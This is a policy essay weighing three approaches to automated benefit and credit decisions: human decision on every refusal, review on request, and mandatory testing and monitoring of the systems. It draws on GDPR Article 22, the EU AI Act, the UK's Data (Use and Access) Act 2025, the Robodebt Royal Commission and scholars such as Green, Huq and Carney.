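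In Europe, Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues propose fixed limits on automation that an organisation could not remove by getting someone's consent. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has focused on protecting an existing law. Its *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, as one of the regulation's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making".

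### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest that European law comes to requiring a human decision-maker. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cancelling a benefit clearly qualifies, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Regulators treat the article as a prohibition, so an organisation must obey it even if nobody complains. On its face, it covers approvals as well as refusals, so it is wider than a rule that covers only adverse decisions.

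There are three exceptions. An organisation may rely on a fully automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that can show that automation is necessary may therefore use software to refuse an applicant, provided that a person will review the refusal if asked. So for many loans, the law requires only review on request, which is weaker than the prohibition.

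For benefits, the important exception is for decisions authorised by law. A parliament can permit automated refusals if the law includes safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims, also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Consent is the weakest of the exceptions on grounds of dignity. Someone who needs money for rent will probably tick any box required to get the payment. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues want "categorical red lines where nominal consent cannot legitimise" high-stakes automation.

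Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an agency cannot avoid the article by adding token human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful and come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines also tell organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage. The EU's highest court has since ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

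This test is sensible, but an outsider will struggle to apply it. A refused claimant cannot see whether the official spent twenty minutes on the file or ten seconds. The agency's records would show this, along with how often its officials change a result. If an official has confirmed 5,000 refusals in a row, the software may be very accurate, but a regulator would have good reason to ask whether the official is really reviewing the cases.

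In November 2025, the European Commission tried to loosen Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Its proposal turned the right into a list of cases in which automation is allowed. Under the proposal, automation could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would have helped lenders in particular, since a person can nearly always decide on a loan.

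The change has not become law, so as of December 2026 Article 22 still applies in its original wording. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the change from its first compromise draft early in 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Parliament still had to settle its own position before it could negotiate with the Council.

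### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. It also includes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness, unless the AI is used to detect financial fraud.

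The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

None of this requires a person to decide each case. An agency could let software refuse claims while a supervisor monitors the results and steps in when something looks wrong. Lawmakers did require more for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for benefit refusals but did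 not.

The Act is also limited to AI systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act. Article 22 has no such limit. The European Commission advises that a tool falls outside the benefits category if it only recommends which office or official should assess an application. Nowak's queue does more because it ranks people by need, and Nowak chose to follow the high-risk duties even where they might not legally apply.

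These duties were due to apply to benefits and credit from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a separate omnibus law in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

| AI system for benefits or credit | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First supplied or used from 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
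| Intended for public authorities, in use before that date | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Private lender's system, in use before that date | Only if its design changes significantly |

As of December 2026, no welfare agency or lender has to comply with Article 14 yet. A lender that finishes its scoring system before the article applies and leaves the design largely unchanged may never have to comply.

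### What it costs to review every refusal

For applications, the one-sided rule greatly weakens the objection that there are too many decisions for people to make. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and its software can approve 85,000 of them. If caseworkers spend half an hour on each of the other 15,000, the agency needs about four full-time staff, rather than the 28 it would need to review every claim.

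Debt collection gets no such saving, because every debt is an adverse decision. If a caseworker had spent three hours on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts, at A$75 an hour, the total would have been about A$179 million, the cost of around 300 staff over the life of the scheme. But the average debt was about A$2,200, so each check would have cost A$225, or about a tenth of the amount demanded. An agency that is confident its debts are real should be able to afford that. If it couldn't afford the checks because they would eliminate most of the debts, then its savings depended on not checking.

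The objection about cost is stronger when the sums are small. No agency would spend A$225 to recover A$60, so the rule would in effect cancel small debts, including some that people really owe. Supporters may find that tradeoff acceptable. Lenders could stop offering small loans, which would hurt some of the applicants the rule is meant to protect. Delay also harms claimants, since someone who waits two months for a person to refuse their claim cannot appeal in the meantime.

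Individual review becomes impossible at the largest scale. In its humanitarian appeal for 2026, which Nowak cites, the United Nations counts 239 million people in need and plans to help 135 million. Spending ten minutes on each of the remaining 104 million would take about 17 million hours, even if agencies knew who they all were. People can still choose the rule and examine doubtful cases, but they cannot personally refuse everyone the money doesn't reach.

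### The hurried signature

A more damaging objection is that a person can approve every adverse decision without providing any of the benefits that supporters want. An official who must clear 200 files a day has a little over two minutes for each. That leaves no time to ring anyone, so facts missing from the file stay missing. If asked why a woman owes A$2,000, the official can only repeat what was on the screen, and nobody has considered her situation. The official might still notice a run of strange cases, but this is much less likely at that speed.

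The signature can make things worse. The woman and any court may take it as a sign that somebody examined her case, and the agency can blame a junior employee.

Supporters should concede all of this, because the objection is to a poor version of what they want. European law partly reflects the same concern. A decision still falls under Article 22 if an official merely confirms the automated result. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. This requirement does not mention time, but an agency that gives overseers two minutes a file could hardly claim to support them.

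The AI Act requires the supplier of a system to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* identifies this as a weakness, because the causes of the bias include the setting in which people use the system. Even if a supplier warns against over-reliance in its manual, an agency can set a daily quota that makes it unavoidable. The paper also argues that a duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce.

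A rule that a person must decide therefore has to specify what the person does. At a minimum, the official should contact the affected person or try to, have the power to reach a different result, and give reasons in their own words. An official cannot do this in two minutes per file, so this remedy for hurried approvals brings back the objection about cost. Even a reviewer with an hour for each case may defer to the software. Nowak wants a person to have the last word but does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

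## The view that review on request is enough

Caseworkers who must approve every refusal spend most of their time on files that nobody disputes. Supporters of review on request would let the system decide and have caseworkers review only the decisions people object to. Patricia Sparrow, who heads an Australian organisation for older people, said in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that such people need to know that a system made the decision, to understand why, and to have "access to a real person with authority to review and change it".

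### The case for letting the system decide

Most automated decisions by Australia's federal government come from relatively simple fixed-rule systems, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department. If the formula is lawful and the inputs are correct, an official who checks the answer adds a delay and may add a mistake. The department repeats the Administrative Review Council's 2004 list of reasons officials make mistakes: Parliament amends the law often, different provisions apply to different periods, staff leave before they have learned the rules, and those who stay are short of time and training. Software can apply the version of the rule that was in force on a given date without relying on an official's memory.

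The income data has also improved since Robodebt. By 2023 most Australian employers were reporting wages through Single Touch Payroll, which sends pay details to the tax office each payday. The government uses these reports to pre-fill the income that benefit recipients declare, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission. An agency has little reason to average a year's income when it knows what someone earned on each payday.

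Kate Chaney, whose bill would restrict automation, accepts part of this case. She told parliament that automation done well can handle routine decisions "faster and more consistently than a human alone" and free public servants for cases that need judgement and empathy.

In the earlier example, the agency's software approves 85,000 of 100,000 claims and would refuse the other 15,000. If staff checked each refusal for half an hour, they would need 7,500 hours. If the software refused those claims itself and one person in ten objected, staff could use the same 7,500 hours to spend five hours on each of the 1,500 disputed cases. That is enough time for a reviewer to ring the claimant, write to an employer and read the reply.

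The reviewer is also more likely to be looking at a real mistake. Suppose 750 of the refusals are wrong. A caseworker who checks every refusal finds an error in at most one file out of 20, and can easily stop looking for them. If all 750 wrongly refused people object, half of the disputed files contain an error. The reviewer has also heard the claimant's side, which the caseworker may not have.

But if only 250 of them object, the other 500 go without their money, however good the review is. Review on request corrects more mistakes than routine checking only if

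*share of wronged people who ask × share of their errors that the reviewer finds > share of all errors that routine checking finds.*

If, to use invented figures, a careful review on request finds 90% of errors and a hurried check of every decision finds 45%, review on request finds more errors overall only if more than half of the wronged people ask for it. The two camps disagree about how many people will ask and how much routine checks catch. Someone who thinks that most wronged people will ask, or that routine checks catch very little, should favour review on request.

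### What the view has to guarantee

The first condition is that notice reaches the person. Many of Robodebt's letters did not, and Deanna Amato learned of her debt only when the government took her tax refund. A general statement on a website that the agency uses automation would not have helped her. The agency has to tell each person about the decision, and it should not treat silence as agreement unless it knows the person received the letter.

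The notice also has to give reasons specific enough to check. "Our records show that we overpaid you" gives a former student nothing to dispute. "Your employer reported A$15,600, and we divided it by 26" would let her see that the agency had counted income in months when she had no job. Fixed-rule systems can easily produce an explanation like this. A lender whose scoring software was trained on data about past borrowers will find it harder, so the case for relying on review on request is weaker there.

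If people get a review only when they ask for one, objecting must be easy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people be able to deal with Services Australia online, by phone or in person, and that the government take account of the public-interest work of legal aid and community legal centres when it considers their funding. An agency that leaves its phone number off its decision letters may report few objections and wrongly conclude that it makes few errors.

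A reviewer also needs the power to replace the system's decision. The New Daily (2026) described an Australian arrangement in which a reviewer, even one at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. A person could win the review and still get the same decision. The Attorney-General's Department warns that automation can also erode officials' skills, and reviewers who have never decided ordinary cases may struggle with disputed ones.

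Finally, the agency must not collect the money during the dispute. The Commission recommended (recommendation 18.1) that staff not start or continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, "subject to any express legal authority to do so". A law that allows collection during a dispute would therefore defeat the rule. The government accepted the recommendation in 2023 but promised only to keep improving recovery practice "within the underpinning legal framework". A debtor could not tell from that promise whether collection would stop.

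Review on request is enough only if the agency also learns from the cases it loses, a condition supporters often leave out. Otherwise, after a reviewer cancels one averaged debt, the next person with a debt calculated the same way still has to challenge it. The Commission recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions with significant legal or policy implications and pass them to senior staff. It also wanted the new tribunal to publish important first-instance decisions on social security, so that outsiders could see when an agency kept losing on the same point.

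### Recommendation 17.1

The Royal Commission's main proposal on automated decisions, recommendation 17.1, is close to this view. It asks the federal government to "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in its services. Where an agency automates decisions, the Commission wanted three things:

- a clear path to review for the people affected;
- information on the department's website, in plain language, that it uses automation and how the process works;
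- access to the business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts can examine them.

The recommendation does not require a person to make each decision, or even each adverse one. The Commission did not call for bringing caseworkers back as a general rule, even after a long inquiry into a scheme that had removed them from most cases.

Recommendation 17.1, however, does not set out all the conditions for review on request. It does not require individual notice or reasons for a particular result. It also does not specify who should do the review, what powers they need or how long it may take. A department could publish a clear web page, offer a slow review by an official who cannot override the decision, and argue that it had complied.

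The access to rules is different in kind from the other two requirements because it can expose a fault before anyone complains. It suits Robodebt especially well. The central rule was a simple division, and a welfare lawyer who read it could have seen the problem without any technical training. Yet community organisations did explain the problem to the minister in December 2016, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Publication would have exposed the fault sooner, but somebody still had to be able to make the government stop. (The Commission's next recommendation, 17.2, concerns a body to monitor and audit these systems.)

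### Australia's unfinished framework

The government accepted recommendation 17.1 in November 2023. This committed it to little, because the recommendation asked it only to consider legislation. Elsewhere in its response, however, the government said it would develop "a comprehensive and consistent legal framework". It set aside more than A$10 million for this work and for reviving the Administrative Review Council, according to Brookes in *Robodebt ruins*.

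At present the rules depend on which law a decision falls under. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 provisions in federal legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some only give permission, while others add safeguards. Under a 2024 law on a register of text-message senders, for example, the regulator must announce on its website that it has automated decisions and under which provisions, so a company applying to register its sender name may have more protection than a person who loses a benefit.

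The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), reports broad support for notice, clear explanations, review rights and ways for people to step in and correct results. Of the 20 people who answered the department's survey, 18 rated the ability to ask for a review as very important, and 17 said the same about having a human who can fix an error. This group is too small to be good evidence of public opinion.

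Publishing the rules has been the most contentious part. In its consultation paper, the department worried that fraudsters could use published rules to design successful claims, and suggested publishing principles or case studies instead. In a submission to the information regulator, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) again raised fraud, along with intellectual property and national security. The concern about fraud is reasonable for rules that select people for investigation, but much weaker for rules that calculate a payment or a debt, because Parliament has already published the formula the software is supposed to follow.

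In May 2026 the department still said that the consultation was "informing the development" of a framework. In July, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* listed the framework among ministers' priorities, as something to "develop", led by the Attorney-General. By December 2026, more than three years after the Commission reported, the framework was still not law.

Chaney's private bill had not become law either. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists two stages, introduction and second reading, both dated 7 September. According to that page's machine-written summary, the bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, require meaningful explanations, and create a public register of systems. It would require a human override only for high-risk automation. So even this bill, which Chaney presents as a remedy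 for government inaction, would let software make many adverse decisions, subject to review.

A few reforms are proceeding separately. One is the duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, but a policy that covers everybody does not tell one person why she owes money. In 2023 the government also promised a right to request meaningful information about how these decisions are made. The government released draft legislation for its next round of privacy reforms on 31 August 2026, according to its *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026).

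Ministers have drawn a rather general lesson from Robodebt. The government's 2023 response, introduced by the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, and the public service minister, Katy Gallagher, called the scheme "not an innocent mistake" and blamed former ministers and serious failings in the public service. When a radio interviewer asked the industry minister, Tim Ayres, in July 2026 whether the scheme had shown the need for human intervention, he replied that the government wanted technology applied fairly, as Ikonomou reported in *Public service to get AI guardrails for fairer system*. He also promised "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making". That could mean a caseworker on every file, a reviewer for people who object, or a department head who is legally responsible for decisions they never see.

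### The United Kingdom's new rule

Britain has gone further and written review on request into its general data protection law. After leaving the European Union, it kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally bans solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed that default, and since February 2026 organisations have generally been allowed to make such decisions if they provide safeguards.

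Under the old rule, for example, a lender needed one of Article 22's exceptions to let software refuse applicants without human involvement. Now it can usually rely on its legitimate interests, a broader ground that requires it to weigh its own purposes against the applicant's interests.

In return, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to any significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, so they still apply if an official approves the result without properly considering it. The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be, and it does not generally require an organisation to suspend a decision while a person contests it.

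Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation that uses such data to make a significant decision by software alone needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either contractual necessity or legal authority. Many disability claims will fall under this rule. The Act also bars organisations from basing solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests". This is a new list of purposes, including crime prevention and emergencies, for which organisations no longer have to weigh their interests against the person's.

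For people who trust human review, this change is a loss, because the old rule made organisations justify automation before using it. Supporters of review on request can answer that the old exceptions for contracts and consent already left many borrowers with only a right to ask for human review. Borrowers now have that right on clearer terms. How useful that right is depends on whether the reviewer has time to reconsider the case.

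### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have let people appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions, including decisions about loans and essential government services. An organisation must tell people that it uses the technology. After an adverse result, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can ask the organisation to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the result, but it must provide this reconsideration only to the extent that doing so is commercially reasonable. A lender might argue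 that carefully reviewing a loan of about A$300 is never commercially reasonable. The people who apply for such loans often have the fewest alternatives.

Unlike the other laws, regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 generally require businesses to let people opt out of automated technology used for significant decisions. Businesses must also give notice beforehand and, on request, explain how the system reached its result. Those already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

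An opt-out is stronger than review because the person never has to undo a bad decision. But a business doesn't have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who considers what they submit and has the authority to overturn the result. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, since they then pay for human review only in disputed cases.

California's rules apply to private businesses, so they do not help anyone whose benefits a state agency cuts. They count lending as a significant decision, but the underlying privacy act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules do not cover many loan applications. Federal law separately requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

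### The burden on the person harmed

The main objection is that this arrangement makes the victim of a mistake responsible for correcting it. That person has a letter and perhaps no money for the week, and must challenge an agency that has the records, the software and the lawyers. The Attorney-General's Department concedes much of this in its consultation paper, which notes that a right to review leaves it to the individual to act, and that Robodebt caused considerable harm before complaints and court cases stopped it. The paper cites two legal scholars, Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, who want safeguards at every stage, including design, rather than only after the decision.

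Supporters can reply that the size of the burden depends on the rules. Under Robodebt, the department asked people to find payslips from years earlier while it took their money. Suppose instead that the notice shows the calculation, the agency has to prove the debt, and collection stops as soon as somebody objects. The same person may then need only to phone and say that she was studying during the months in question. At 5% interest, waiting six months for an average Robodebt debt of A$2,200 costs the agency only about A$55.

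Suspension also gives the agency a reason to finish the review, since it cannot collect the money until the review is done. Some people will object just to gain time, and an agency would have to accept this drawback.

Making it easier to object brings in more objections. Large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, according to Boughey (2026) in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A chatbot can help someone who writes poorly to make a good case, but it can also produce long submissions with little substance that fill a reviewer's day. If the agency does not hire more reviewers as objections rise, the five hours in the earlier example soon shrink to the half-hour that review on request was supposed to improve on.

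The reply works least well for people who never respond. A pause that begins only when someone objects does not help a person who is ill, has moved or is too frightened to open the letter. An agency could wait until it has reached the person, or have a caseworker examine every debt that goes unanswered. That would protect them, but staff would have to handle the case of everyone who stays silent, which in Robodebt's 2015 pilots was about 60% of people.

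The effect of suspending a decision during review also depends on the decision. An agency that decides to cut an existing benefit can keep paying it until the review is over. The US Supreme Court required something similar in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. But a claimant who loses the review may have to repay the money, which could deter people from asking for one. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so suspending a refusal leaves them where they were. They need an interim payment or a decision within days, and a refused borrower who needs a car to start work on Monday needs the lender to review the refusal before then.

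## The view that the system must be tested because human review is weak

A caseworker who checks every refusal and a reviewer who checks only disputed ones must both recognise when a computer's output is wrong. People who hold a third view doubt that officials can do this reliably. They would rather require agencies to prove that a system works before using it and to keep checking it afterwards.

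### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test, before launching an algorithm, whether its staff could oversee it.

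Green argues that officials mostly can't spot a system's bad predictions. An agency usually buys a predictive system because it expects the system to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. Green concludes from experiments and field studies that officials accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and that training and explanations do not fix this.

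The power to override a system does not help if people use it badly, and an agency cannot tell whether overrides help just by counting them. Suppose loan officers reverse 100 of a system's decisions. If 40 of those decisions were wrong and 60 were right, the officers have corrected 40 mistakes and made 60 new ones. When the choice is yes or no, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. Overrides may still be worthwhile below that point if the errors they correct are mostly wrongful refusals, which do more harm than wrongful approvals.

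Green also complains that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only worth using if it can change some sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough. If an agency expects its staff to override a system often, Green advises it to improve the system or stop using it.

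Requiring human review also shifts blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green would hold the chief responsible for choosing the system and the companies responsible for supplying it.

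Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A caseworker checking a welfare debt has an easier task because the earnings are on record and an employer can confirm them. Green's argument therefore applies more directly to credit scoring than to Robodebt. He also notes an exception in Pennsylvania, where child protection staff caught many of a tool's errors.

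### What an agency would have to prove

As an alternative, Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the human and letting the software run. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it in a written report. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, whether the agency could use the system would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests show that the system can be trusted.

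| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | Software makes most or all of the decision | People make most or all of it, with software only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People make most or all of it, with software only where research shows a benefit | People alone decide |

If the agency wants staff to oversee the software, it must also show in the report that they can. Green suggests testing this first through quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who will do the work. The agency should assume that oversight fails until the evidence shows otherwise. After launch, it must record what staff do, including their overrides.

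A welfare agency could run such a test with 500 old files for which investigators have already established the right answer. It would give caseworkers the files along with the software's results, 50 of which are wrong. If the caseworkers caught only 20 of the 50, the agency would know before launch that they would miss most of the software's errors.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency may use the system. Green bases this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology.

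Income averaging should have failed the first stage. Officers had investigated thousands of earlier cases, so the department could have run averaging on those files and compared the results with the debts officers had calculated. Testers would have needed to compare Robodebt's debts with what people owed under the law to find its central fault, because software that correctly divides a salary by 26 would pass a test of whether it follows its instructions.

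Testing the software alone would also miss faults in the process around it, such as letters sent to old addresses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies a broader method to a Dutch city's tool for assessing welfare eligibility. The tool applies legal rules, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers worked with eight participants from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how the people, software and complaints procedures fitted together, then looked for ways the whole system could fail. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed, including wrongful decisions that people could not contest. The study did not measure how often these possible failures happen.

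### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for giving people a general right to have a human decide their case, and finds that none justifies it. The grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals, and wider effects on society.

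People object that a machine judges them by what others have done. Huq answers that human decision-makers do not always have individual evidence either. People also worry that machines give governments and large companies more power over everyone else. Huq shares this worry, but thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by each asking for a human.

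Huq accepts that the state should not use machines where it lacks good data or cannot measure what it wants to predict, or where a decision involves moral judgement. Elsewhere, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a lender predicts a 10% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 100 of them should default. This is a weak guarantee, since a lender could assign every borrower the average default rate and be perfectly calibrated without telling good borrowers from bad ones.

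Huq uses "well-calibrated" in a broader sense. At a minimum, a well-calibrated system learns from sound data and performs as well as the industry normally expects. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq accepts that lawyers still have to work out what this requires. The industry standard is a weak test, because if all lenders use the same poor data, each can claim to meet it. The definition also suits machine learning better than fixed rules. Robodebt had no training data, so the nearest equivalent to good calibration would be correct inputs and a rule that matches the law.

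Huq would enforce this right through mandatory audits or an ombudsman, and he explains why in the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and used data to estimate students' grades. Huq warns that if families could appeal, wealthier ones would probably do so more often. A human reviewer might wrongly raise low grades that some of their children deserved, so the appeals could add more mistakes than they removed.

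The essay also discusses MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 claims by algorithm, and about 85% of those accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were false. Huq compares the 44% rate to flipping a coin and asks whether any affordable system can detect fraud well. But the figures also support human involvement, because the share of false accusations was about half as high when staff took part, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

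### The argument from consistency

Two people in the same circumstances should get the same decision. When officials have discretion, the decision can depend on which official handles the case. Green writes that officials who deal directly with the public must treat everyone equally under the rules and also respond to each person's situation, and that there is no formula for balancing the two. He also cites studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

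Discretion can also favour articulate people. Suppose two women miss the same deadline because of the same illness. One writes a clear letter, attaches a doctor's note and uses the phrase "exceptional circumstances". The other speaks little English and says only that she was sick. A well-meaning official may excuse the first and refuse the second. Software that requires the same dates and certificate from both women is less likely to reward good writing, though the second woman may still need help with the form.

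An agency can measure how inconsistent its caseworkers are by giving the same 50 files to 20 of them and counting how often they disagree. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets Huq as wanting better decisions "whether by humans or by machines". If so, it makes sense to test the staff as well as the software, and to compare a new system with the officials it would replace.

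Consistency is valuable only if the rule treats the right cases as alike. Robodebt's averaging treated everyone with the same annual income alike, but the law based entitlements on fortnightly income. Australia's aged-care department has since cited consistency to defend limits on assessors' discretion, and the strength of that argument depends on whether its tool records the differences between people that affect their care.

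The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more generally that automated decisions often rely too heavily on facts that can be expressed as numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. They also accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly. Adding a reviewer may therefore fail to restore the facts that were left out. If those facts are essential, an official may need to make the decision from the start.

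### Carney and recommendation 17.2

Carney supports people's right to challenge individual decisions, but argues that Robodebt showed how little such challenges can do about large-scale errors. Only about 400 of the 794,000 Robodebt debts, or one in 2,000, reached merits review at the tribunal. Even if the tribunal had decided every case correctly, almost everyone else would still have had a debt unless the department changed its method.

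Recommendation 17.2 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asks the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to "monitor and audit" automated decision-making. The body would examine technical aspects and the effects on fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not mention lawfulness, although Robodebt's main fault was legal. An auditor could interpret fairness broadly enough to include lawfulness, but the recommendation does not give it power to stop a system, so it could only publish a critical report while the system continued to operate.

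Carney prefers a proposal by two other legal scholars, Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, for a body that would review individual cases and continuously monitor systems. The monitoring would put into practice something like Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision.

Continuous monitoring matters because a system that is lawful at launch can become unlawful later. In April 2022, Australia changed its law to let officials choose whether to cancel certain unemployment payments. The automated system continued to treat cancellation as mandatory. The department took ten months to pause the penalties after it recognised the problem.

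Carney also rejects the common idea of matching safeguards to a system's level of risk. In another Australian case, Centrelink's computers misapplied the law on earnings that fell across two payment fortnights. Each error was small, so a regulator might have classed the system as low risk. But there were at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, and the errors added up over long periods. Carney would start from the harms people suffer, including time spent dealing with the system and loss of control over their affairs.

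Carney is more pessimistic than Green about public approval before launch. He thinks independent public hearings would probably protect people, but that governments will not hold them because of the cost, the delay and the politics. A government that expects a measure to save billions will not reveal it before the budget. Carney therefore suggests launching such measures as trials, which officials could change after hearing from the people affected, even if the expected savings fall. Robodebt shows the weakness of this compromise, because the department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilot. A trial offers little protection unless someone outside the department can block its expansion.

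The monitoring body must also be willing to use its powers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had strong powers during Robodebt but did not use them, and it left doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Carney attributes this to a culture of "keeping in with government".

The government has made little progress on recommendation 17.2. Carney notes that the Attorney-General's consultation paper on automated decisions overlooked monitoring and enforcement entirely. Australia established an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but its enforcement powers are unclear.

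### "Human in the loop" as reassurance

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) renews Green's complaint about false security. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how well they treat the environment. The phrase makes sense for a remotely controlled machine, where an operator receives information from sensors and sends instructions back. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such loop, and the phrase does not specify what the official can see, when they can step in or whether they ever change anything.

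Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether any evidence supports it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. An agency could answer by publishing how often its staff change a result and how often an independent check finds those changes correct.

General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is even harder to check. Relins and Birks (2026) use policing as an example in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A system built for one task might produce a risk score, and an officer can add context that the system lacked. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis the officer would have written. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, and so ends up redoing the job.

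The same would happen with a disability claim that includes 300 pages of medical records. Suppose an AI summary leaves out one specialist's letter. The caseworker can check the summary's statements against the pages it cites, but will find the missing letter only by reading the records. An agency that wants every summary checked thoroughly must give up most of the time it hoped to save.

Testing can reduce this work. If staff read the full records for one claim in 50, chosen at random, they can estimate how often the summaries mislead. But Relins and Birks doubt that agencies can test general-purpose AI adequately either. Open-ended writing has no settled standard of correctness, and results from one setting or version of a model may not apply to another. They want police to pause operational use of these models until better tests exist, and to prefer single-task systems where possible.

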